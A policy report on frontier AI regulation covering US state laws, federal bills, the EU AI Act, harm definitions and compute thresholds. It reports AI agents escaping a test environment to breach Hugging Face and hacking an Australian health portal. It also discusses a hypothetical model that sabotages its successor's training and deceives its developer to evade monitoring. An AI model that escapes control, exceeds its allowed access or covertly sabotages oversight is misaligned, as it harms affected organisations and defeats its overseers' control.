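# Regulating Frontier AI Developers Without Penalising the Careful Ones

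## The problem and the laws in play

Frontier AI regulation governs the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It addresses catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or very large damage. Other laws cover everyday harms, such as those from a biased hiring tool. The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted frontier AI rules. Congress is considering several bills but has passed none.

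Besides catastrophe, the people who write these rules worry about penalising careful developers. Safety work takes money and time, so a developer that does a lot of it may lose ground to one that does little. A badly designed law can make that disadvantage worse, and much of the argument over frontier regulation is about whether a better law could remove it.

### How developers make and release a frontier model

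A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It is built on a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. The weights start out random, and the network is useless until training adjusts them.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network processes an enormous collection of text, code and images and repeatedly predicts what comes next. After each batch, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, engineers give the model examples of good answers, then set it tasks and score its attempts, and the scores determine which behaviour becomes more likely. Much of a model's skill at programming and long tasks comes from this stage, as does its tendency to refuse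 certain requests. Engineers measure the scale of training by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used. Several laws use a figure of 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion, to decide which models count as frontier models.

Developers often give a new model to their own staff, for programming and research, before they release it to outsiders. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them after that.

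Few organisations can build frontier models. The chips, and the data centres and electricity to run them, cost billions of dollars. Experienced researchers are scarce, and a company needs revenue from its last model, or very patient investors, to pay for the next one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) put the number of frontier labs at roughly five and argued that, with so few companies to inspect, a government could run safety assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry of assessors.

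Developers can do safety work at every stage. Before training, a developer can remove hazardous material from the data, such as detailed protocols for growing dangerous viruses, and secure its computers against theft of the model's weights. During training, it can pause to test unfinished versions and train the model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Once the model is ready, the developer can measure its dangerous capabilities, invite outside experts to attack it, add filters that block harmful exchanges and monitor for misuse after launch. It can also limit who gets access to the model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, says Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. All of these measures take staff, computing power or time.

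### Two aims that can conflict

A frontier law has to cover the developers that could cause severe harm. Its designers would also like to avoid putting careful developers at a competitive disadvantage. A hypothetical case shows how a law can achieve the first goal but not the second.

Suppose a law requires developers to withhold any model they find can help an amateur make a pathogen. Company A tests for six weeks, finds the ability, and withholds its model for two more months while it builds filters. Company B runs light tests over a weekend, finds nothing, and releases its model. Both have obeyed the law. It covers the right companies and the right danger, but it gives both companies a reason to test less, because a developer that doesn't find the ability can release without delay.

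The obvious solution is to require careful and less careful developers to run the same tests. Someone must then specify the tests, decide which companies have to run them, and check that they were run properly. A testing programme that five large companies can afford may also be too expensive for a new competitor.

Lawmakers also cannot simply go easier on companies known for caution. Anthropic has long presented itself as the developer that will make sacrifices for safety and push for tough regulation. It had been circulating a draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. That reading is open to dispute, but a reputation that a single leak can put in doubt is a poor basis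 for a legal category. A law based on what each company did would not need such a category.

### Regulating models, uses or companies

Lawmakers can attach duties to a use of AI, a model or a company, and much of a law's effect depends on that choice.

Rules on uses apply to whoever uses AI for a given purpose. A bank that screens loan applicants with AI must follow them whichever model it has bought. The National Taxpayers Union (2025), an American advocacy group, recommends regulating applications rather than the underlying technology because the uses of AI differ so much between sectors. The International Center for Law & Economics would rely on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products while evidence accumulates. It sees value in waiting because the costs of regulation may be impossible to reverse.

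This is a strong position for ordinary harms. It fits catastrophic risk less well, because some of the most worrying events have happened before any customer was involved, and a rule about customers' uses does not cover them. Representative Erin Houchin gave an example in July 2026, when she and five colleagues introduced a federal bill on frontier AI. She said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week and got into other systems.

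Rules on models cover such cases by applying to the developer of any model that exceeds a technical threshold, usually an amount of training compute. Rules on companies select developers by characteristics of the company, such as its spending on AI research, and can cover all of its conduct, including models it never sells. Existing laws combine these types of rules. The EU AI Act regulates high-risk uses and sets separate duties for general-purpose models, while California's SB 53 identifies models by compute and reserves its heavier duties for developers with large revenues.

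### The argument in six premises

In this report, a trigger is a measurable fact, such as compute or spending, that brings a model or company under a rule. A common rule is a binding requirement on every developer that meets the same trigger.

1. The gravest harms from AI come chiefly from frontier development.
2. A workable trigger can identify the developers that do it.
3. Safety work costs those developers something in competition.
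4. Restraint by one developer is therefore hard to sustain.
5. A common rule can remove the disadvantage.
6. It can do so without entrenching incumbents or handing the lead to developers outside its reach.

Most of the legislative fighting so far has been over what should trigger regulation. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado warns that a definition drawn too broadly burdens fairly benign models, while one drawn too narrowly misses dangerous ones. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of California's SB 1047 objected that its fixed threshold would do both, catching development well behind the frontier and missing smaller models that had reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training. The objection about smaller models also challenges the opening premise. If a cheap model can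 do this year what only a frontier model could do last year, the danger does not stay with five companies, and a law aimed at them delays the spread of the capability without containing it.

The claims about competition have wide support, but so far most of it consists of arguments from incentives. In a textbook, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, grants that voluntary measures can move faster than government, but points out that companies may lack reasons to consider harm to others and may face competitive pressure. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. These arguments do not show how large the handicap is for careful developers. If safety work turned out to be cheap, or if customers paid extra for it, one developer could be careful alone without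 much trouble. Careful developers would then not need a law to protect them, though a law would still have to deal with careless ones.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, went beyond pressure and called for legislation in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He wanted a statute requiring truly independent monitors inside every AI company. Such a law would help only if inspectors could tell real testing from a show of it. Otherwise, Company B in the example above would file more paperwork but carry on as before.

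Advocates for small companies disagree on the last premise with the lawmakers who say they are protecting them. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from the start-up advocacy group Engine, argues that the shared state template "may suit the largest developers but should worry everyone else", because start-ups build their products on the regulated models. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the July bill, said it would cover only a handful of companies and spare small innovators the red tape, because it ties coverage to heavy spending on AI research. Both can be partly right, since a start-up may have no duties under the law and still pay more for the model its product uses. A separate difficulty is that a law that slows domestic companies may not affect their foreign rivals.

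### The laws and bills in December 2026

The main measures, oldest first:

- **EU AI Act.** The European Union enacted it in June 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. CSIS found that it covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any US state law.
- **California SB 1047.** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have placed duties on developers, suppliers of computing power and even auditors, and included a "kill switch" provision for shutting a model down completely.
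- **California SB 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it in September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Center Forward (2026) records. Developers must publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and report incidents, and employees who blow the whistle get legal protection.
- **New York RAISE Act.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.
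- **Illinois SB 315.** Illinois enacted it in mid-2026. It follows the other two state laws and adds a compulsory independent audit for large frontier developers, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had failed to get in California and New York.
- **Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), duties would rise with the developer's size, and one national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. It has not become law.
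- **Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act.** Trahan released it on 19 November 2026, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. It would leave stronger state laws standing and contains no binding federal safety standards.
- **SAFE AI Act.** Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed by early December. The Commerce Department could block a dangerous model, but most of the other measures would wait 18 months.
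- **MONITOR Act.** Schiff introduced it in the Senate on 3 December 2026. Developers would need government approval before each release of an advanced model.

The details of the last three come from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which rates the SAFE AI Act the strongest because government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before even internal use. All the federal bills are short of time, because any that this Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those eleven had reached the House floor.

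The three state laws are very similar and share a philosophy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, sets out the reasoning behind California's. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly concludes that all three laws are right to start with compulsory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Under each statute, a developer can also meet some state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster explains in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

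CSIS, whose comparison stops in June 2026, concluded that heavy-handed state bills fail and modest ones pass, and that the kill switch had lost its backers. That last point is already out of date, because on 18 November Newsom, who had vetoed the original kill switch, proposed giving California emergency power to shut down AI systems. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that his plan also includes baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building better ones. The legislature may not adopt the plan.

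The White House has meanwhile acted without a statute. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. The commitment has no legal force, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the signatories have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. In an August policy paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that the administration was regularly preventing frontier releases, on criteria it had not specified. If so, American developers already face a government check before release, and a careful company cannot know whether its care will help it pass.

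## Which harms count as severe and irreversible

Frontier AI laws are meant to prevent certain harms, whereas ordinary liability law makes people pay for damage afterwards. Supporters justify this difference by arguing that a catastrophe would be very large, that nobody could reverse it, or that nobody could afford to pay for it. A harm can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

### Why compensation may not be enough

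A large harm kills many people or destroys a great deal of property. Size alone doesn't rule out compensation. If a fire destroys $2 billion of warehouses, a rich enough company can pay to rebuild them. Small changes in probability matter more when the harm is large. Cutting the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss from 1% to 0.5% saves $50 million a year on average, enough to justify a lot of spending on testing.

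An irreversible harm is one that nobody can undo, and it can be small. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber security agency, described an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user, and could not reverse the change. A death is a much graver irreversible harm, since money may help the family but cannot bring the person back. Irreversibility favours prevention because regulators usually improve rules after accidents, and some accidents are too severe to let happen even once.

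A harm may also exceed everything the responsible company owns. Suppose a developer has assets of $200 million, and each year its model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $2 million. A testing programme that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected damage but save the company $1 million. If liability is its only motive, the company will skip the tests, even if it is certain that a court would hold it liable.

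Real companies could be in this position. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, treats a company as a large frontier developer once it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The bill's threshold for catastrophic property damage is $1 billion, twenty times that revenue. The argument weakens as developers get richer. A company with $100 billion in assets could pay for a $10 billion accident, so it would have good reason to buy the tests, but it still could not pay for a pandemic.

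Compulsory insurance might restore some of the incentive to be careful, because an insurer would charge careless developers more. But insurers set prices from past losses, and they have no record of AI catastrophes. They would also cap their payouts.

A law can require prevention and still preserve liability. New York's amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), leaves victims' existing legal remedies intact, though it gives them no new right to sue. By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would exempt a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The developer in the example would then lose even its $2 million incentive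 to take care.

### What the legal definitions cover

California's SB 53 set the pattern for the American definitions. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer's work includes developing, storing and using the model as well as releasing it, so a model that the company never sells can still pose a catastrophic risk. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

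- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

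New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York also specifies that a fall in a company's share price is not property damage. The figure of 50 people looks more like the result of negotiation than of calculation. One analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee put the threshold at more than 100 deaths, and a later one put it at more than 50. New York's threshold was also 100 deaths before the bill was amended, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

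The federal FRONTIER Act keeps California's numerical thresholds, single-incident test and exclusions, and like New York's law it does not count lost share value. Its most important change is to add cyber weapons to the list of weapons. Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to write malicious code, then uses the code to shut down a power grid, killing 60 people. The state definitions do not cover this, because humans directed the attack and the code is not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The federal definition would cover it if the model gave help that was not publicly available.

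The bill also defines an "acceptable" level of risk reduction, which the state laws do not. A developer reaches it when the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with each weighted by likelihood and size. This allows a very useful model to carry more risk than a trivial one. The test also depends heavily on forecasts of benefit, which the developer has a strong incentive to overstate.

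The EU regulates what it calls systemic risk, which its code of practice narrows to four dangers. The Center for Data Innovation lists them as loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. None is defined by a number of deaths or a dollar amount, and the American definitions have no equivalent of harmful manipulation.

Anthropic uses the phrase "catastrophic risk" differently from the American laws. Its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), applies the phrase in its "plain meaning" to the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The company deals with the statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. Anthropic's meaning sets a higher bar for severity, since an attack that killed 60 people could meet the state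 definitions without destabilising global systems. But it also covers more kinds of harm. For example, an AI system that quietly gained lasting influence over governments might fit Anthropic's meaning but none of the statutes.

### Reportable incidents

The American laws also define a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the government. In all three states this means any of the following:

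- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

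The FRONTIER Act removes the injury requirement from the items on model weights and loss of control. California allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York, Illinois and the federal bill allow 72 hours. All four shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The following table applies these definitions to five hard cases, assuming each model used enough training compute to count as a frontier model.

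| Case | Catastrophic risk under US definitions | Reportable under state laws | Reportable under FRONTIER Act | EU's listed dangers | Anthropic's plain meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, no harm yet | Possibly, depending on what the model can do | No | Yes | Not in itself | Not in itself |
| Thousands of small frauds | Not unless they form one incident | No | No | Possibly manipulation | Only at an extreme scale |
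| Model sabotages its successor's training | Possibly | Only if deception clause applies | Probably | Loss of control | Yes, if it makes a later global catastrophe more likely |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Arguable, but no catastrophe occurred | Probably not | Probably | Cyberattack, loss of control | No |
| Medicare portal breach | Arguable, but no catastrophe occurred | Probably not | Arguable | Cyberattack | No |

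Suppose a thief copies a model's weights and does nothing with them for six months. The developer cannot get the copy back, so the theft is already irreversible, but the states require no report until someone is hurt. The 24-hour rule doesn't help, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and the theft doesn't count as one until then. By the time a report is due, the government has lost its best chance to prepare. The federal wording is better here because it makes the theft itself reportable.

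A catastrophic risk may have existed even before the theft, because the state definition covers how a developer stores a model, and weak security around a model that can help build a biological weapon is a foreseeable danger. But a risk alone does not trigger an incident report.

**Many small harms.** Suppose criminals use a model to commit 20,000 frauds of $100,000 each. The total is $2 billion, twice the threshold, but the single-incident test counts each fraud separately. The clause on theft doesn't cover the frauds either, because humans directed them. The harm might qualify if one unsupervised model ran the whole campaign, because none of the American texts defines an "incident" and a court could treat the campaign as one. That argument would be much weaker if unconnected gangs committed the frauds.

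Suppose a developer uses a model for its own research, and the model secretly alters the training data so that the next model will hide certain behaviour. Nobody is injured, so the state clause on loss of control does not apply. The deception clause might apply, but only if the model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring and the episode shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. It would not cover a model that damaged its successor by mistake.

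Anthropic's policy describes AI systems that could commit sabotage that permanently makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could influence both the training of later models and the evidence about their safety. It also notes that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed. This is a serious problem for any reporting law, because developers cannot report sabotage they have not detected.

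In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and used exposed credentials and software vulnerabilities to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and four other platforms. The intrusion led to disruption and the removal of data, according to the OECD incident database entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026).

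The models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which closely resembles the conduct described in the American definitions. But nothing suggests that they caused the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage those definitions require. The state clause on loss of control requires an injury, so it does not apply either. The deception clause would require evidence that the models had deceived OpenAI, and escaping through a weak point is not necessarily deception. Under the FRONTIER Act, the loss of control would probably be enough to qualify.

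A duty to report a model's escape does not by itself require a developer to prevent one. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to go further and sought to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was working on a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026) and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The government disclosed the breach in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare,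 Albanese reveals*, 2026).

This case is harder than Hugging Face because the federal bill does not define "loss of control". The agent was still pursuing the research task, but by means that its developer presumably did not want. OpenAI could argue that the agent behaved badly but was still under control. Regulators could reply that an agent that breaks into a government system is outside anyone's control in the sense that matters. The regulators' reading better fits the purpose of incident reporting, but the bill should define the term.

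ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Albanese also complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. The FRONTIER Act would have helped Australia only indirectly, because its ordinary incident reports go to the US Commerce Department, not to the organisation the agent broke into.

An agent can gain unwanted internet access without escaping. In another case, a mistake by Irregular, an outside testing company, let OpenAI's agents go online. AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reports that Anthropic had disclosed a similar error a week earlier. If a tester mistakenly leaves internet access open and an agent uses it, the developer may have lost control even though the agent evaded nothing. The federal bill uses "evading control" in its definition of catastrophic risk and "loss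 of control" in its definition of an incident, so the distinction could decide whether a report is due.

Another problem is that deadlines start only when a developer knows something, so a company with poor monitoring reports later than one that watches its models closely. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites sources who say that OpenAI did not notice one such attack for a week. California's 15 days run from discovery of the incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, and Illinois and the federal bill use the same test. This stops a company from postponing the deadline by delaying its own conclusion, but it does not correct for poor monitoring.

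### Does the narrow scope neglect everyday harms?

AI can also seriously harm one person at a time. Software may reject a qualified job applicant because of her race, a scammer may use a cloned voice to empty a pensioner's account, or a chatbot may encourage a child to hurt himself. A law limited to disasters with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage will rarely apply to these cases. Critics can fairly say that these harms are happening now, while most of the catastrophes remain hypothetical.

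Defenders reply that other laws cover these harms. The Center for Data Innovation points to Colorado's statute and California's rules on automated decisions, and to amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, all of which govern how people use AI. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI legislation already focuses on issues such as bias and discrimination. The FRONTIER Act would displace some state rules on catastrophic risk but keep generally applicable laws, rules on the use of AI and laws protecting minors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

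The reply is convincing for discrimination. An employer can run a biased hiring tool on a small, cheap model, so a law limited to frontier models would miss much of the problem. Fraud is similar, since it is already a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses. The reply is weaker for harm to children, which may result from how a company trained its chatbot rather than how a separate customer used it. A law on use can still apply if the developer runs the chatbot itself, but someone has to pass and enforce that law. A narrow frontier law is defensible only if it leaves other laws free to address these harms.

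### Do the thresholds miss a gradual loss of control?

The definitions could also be too narrow, leaving out some of the gravest outcomes. Suppose companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems over ten years. The systems write most of the software, manage the power grid and train their successors. Each step saves money, and none causes an accident. Eventually people want to change course but can't, because they no longer understand the systems or can't run essential services without them.

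This could be as irreversible as any harm that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent, yet it might never involve a single incident with 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The legislative findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53 list loss of control as a possible source of catastrophic risk, but the operative definition covers it only when it threatens a disaster of that size. The law's threshold is based on the size of a harm and largely ignores whether anyone could reverse it.

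Lawmakers could copy Anthropic's plain meaning or follow the EU in listing loss of control without a number. Either would cover the gradual case more naturally, but both are vague. A company can decide for itself what "fundamental destabilisation" means in a voluntary policy, but a court imposing a fine needs a test the company could have understood beforehand. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion are arbitrary, but they are clear.

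A better solution would keep the numerical thresholds for catastrophes and require developers to report early signs of losing control even if no one has been injured. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this. It would cover a model's escape or the theft of its weights, but probably not a slow transfer of authority that every manager involved had approved. Because the bill doesn't define "loss of control", the first developer to face a penalty could plausibly argue that it had been in control all along.

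## Drawing the line by model: training compute and capability

The American definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident apply only to frontier models. If someone steals a model outside that category, its developer does not have to report the theft, however dangerous the model is. Every frontier law enacted so far relies mainly on a training compute threshold to determine which models count as frontier.

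### Estimating training compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token of training data, the network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. (Nearly all of a model's parameters are weights.) The training algorithm needs about four more operations per parameter to work out the adjustments. This gives engineers a rule of thumb:

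training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations, about a third of the American threshold of 10^26. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the threshold.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion for each token, its training would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far below the American threshold.

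Outsiders rarely know these figures, so they estimate compute from the hardware. Suppose a company runs 25,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they average well below full speed. The run takes 8.6 × 10^25 operations if they average 40% of full speed, and 1.08 × 10^26 if they average 50%. An outsider who guesses wrong about the chips' efficiency can therefore put the model on the wrong side of the line.

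### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer has to reserve chips before it starts training, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. It can therefore tell in advance whether the law will apply, and the law can impose duties before the model exists. Nobody can be sure what a model can do until it is at least partly trained.

Compute is also expensive. At $2 per chip per hour, the run above would cost $120 million, so a threshold at that level excludes university laboratories and most start-ups with no need for a written exemption.

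The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations. A developer whose model exceeds it must notify the European Commission, which presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is an exception. California, New York and Illinois use 10^26, as does the federal FRONTIER Act, and none of them allows such a rebuttal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, largely followed the state definitions too.

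Neither number marks a known point at which models become dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that 10^26 did not come from any finding in machine learning. Supporters of California's vetoed SB 1047 mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law routinely uses rough proxies, but they object to this one because the relationship between compute and danger keeps changing.

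### How a fixed number becomes too broad and too narrow

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the 10^26 threshold and a revenue test for the heavier duties give SB 53 a clear and narrow scope for now. But more models should cross the threshold as chips get cheaper and companies buy more of them. The research group Epoch AI projected in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that about ten notable models would exceed 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 would be well behind the best models of their time. A regulator with a small technical staff would have to read the paperwork for them as well as for the few models it was worried about.

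A lower compute threshold will cover many developers sooner. Anthropic's leaked draft bill classed models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the investor David Sacks objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

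Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. This means that a developer can reach the same capability each year with a sixth of the compute. A capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need:

- about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year;
- about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years;
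- about 4.6 × 10^23 after three years.

At that rate, the compute needed for the capability would drop below even the EU's threshold in about 15 months. After two years, better algorithms would have cut the cost of a $120 million run to about $3.3 million, even if chip prices didn't fall. The sixfold figure is an average, and progress on a particular dangerous skill could be faster or slower. But even at threefold a year, the compute needed would fall ninefold in two years.

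Both problems can occur at once. By 2028 the law could cover dozens of mediocre, inefficiently trained models and miss an efficiently trained one that is better at designing pathogens than any model available in 2026.

How much the second problem matters depends on why lawmakers want to regulate the frontier. If they are worried about unfamiliar abilities, which appear first in the most capable models, a high threshold can work for as long as those models also use the most compute. But a specific ability, such as helping an amateur make a virus, stays dangerous even when developers can produce it with less compute, so models that have it will eventually fall below a fixed threshold.

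### Anthropic's models below the line

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

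The figure apparently covers post-training too. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification to that effect from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows exceptions and guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26.

If Nesov is right, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under the American laws, because one model above the threshold is enough. But many of the duties apply to each frontier model separately:

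- **Transparency reports.** In California, according to the National Law Review, a frontier developer must publish one at or before the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. A Claude model below the threshold needs no report.
- **Safety frameworks.** In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act requires a large developer's framework to cover each of its frontier models. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and decides whether to use a model internally. The company could leave models below the threshold out of it.
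- **Incident reports.** If a model below the threshold escaped from its testing environment, the clauses on loss of control would not apply.

Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, so the public has lost little so far. A less forthcoming company could use the same efficient methods and publish nothing. If it had never trained a model above 10^26, it would have no duties under these laws, whatever its revenue.

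Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same month, and one used 1.5 × 10^26 operations and the other 6 × 10^25. Only the first has to publish a report on its model. This puts the less efficient company at a disadvantage, regardless of how careful either company was. For the state laws the disadvantage is small, because a report takes little work to write. It would be much larger under a law that made companies wait for government approval.

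The disclosure also weakens the claim that compute is easy to measure. The developer can measure it, but outsiders had been getting it wrong. Nesov had guessed that one family of Claude models used about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, he considered a figure four times lower and suggested several explanations, including a different number format and less efficient use of the chips. A regulator that could inspect the company's records would do better, but one that relied on public information could misjudge compute badly enough to miss a violation. Epoch AI's forecast of ten models by 2026 may also have been too high, if it relied on similar public estimates.

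Some of the most capable models may still exceed the threshold, because developers can use efficiency gains to build stronger models instead of using less compute. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer would still need about 10^26 operations to match Fable 5.0 today, and more to beat it. Another year of similar progress would put a model as strong as Fable 5.0 well below the threshold.

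### Getting more capability from the same training compute

A developer can also make a model more capable in ways that add little to its training compute, or nothing at all.

Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that relies on scoring the model's attempts at tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that when lawmakers first adopted compute thresholds, experts assumed pretraining used roughly 99% of the compute. By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training's share at 10% to 20%. The American laws count this compute, so a developer can't use reinforcement learning to avoid the threshold altogether. But this compute may add much more capability than the same amount would in pretraining.

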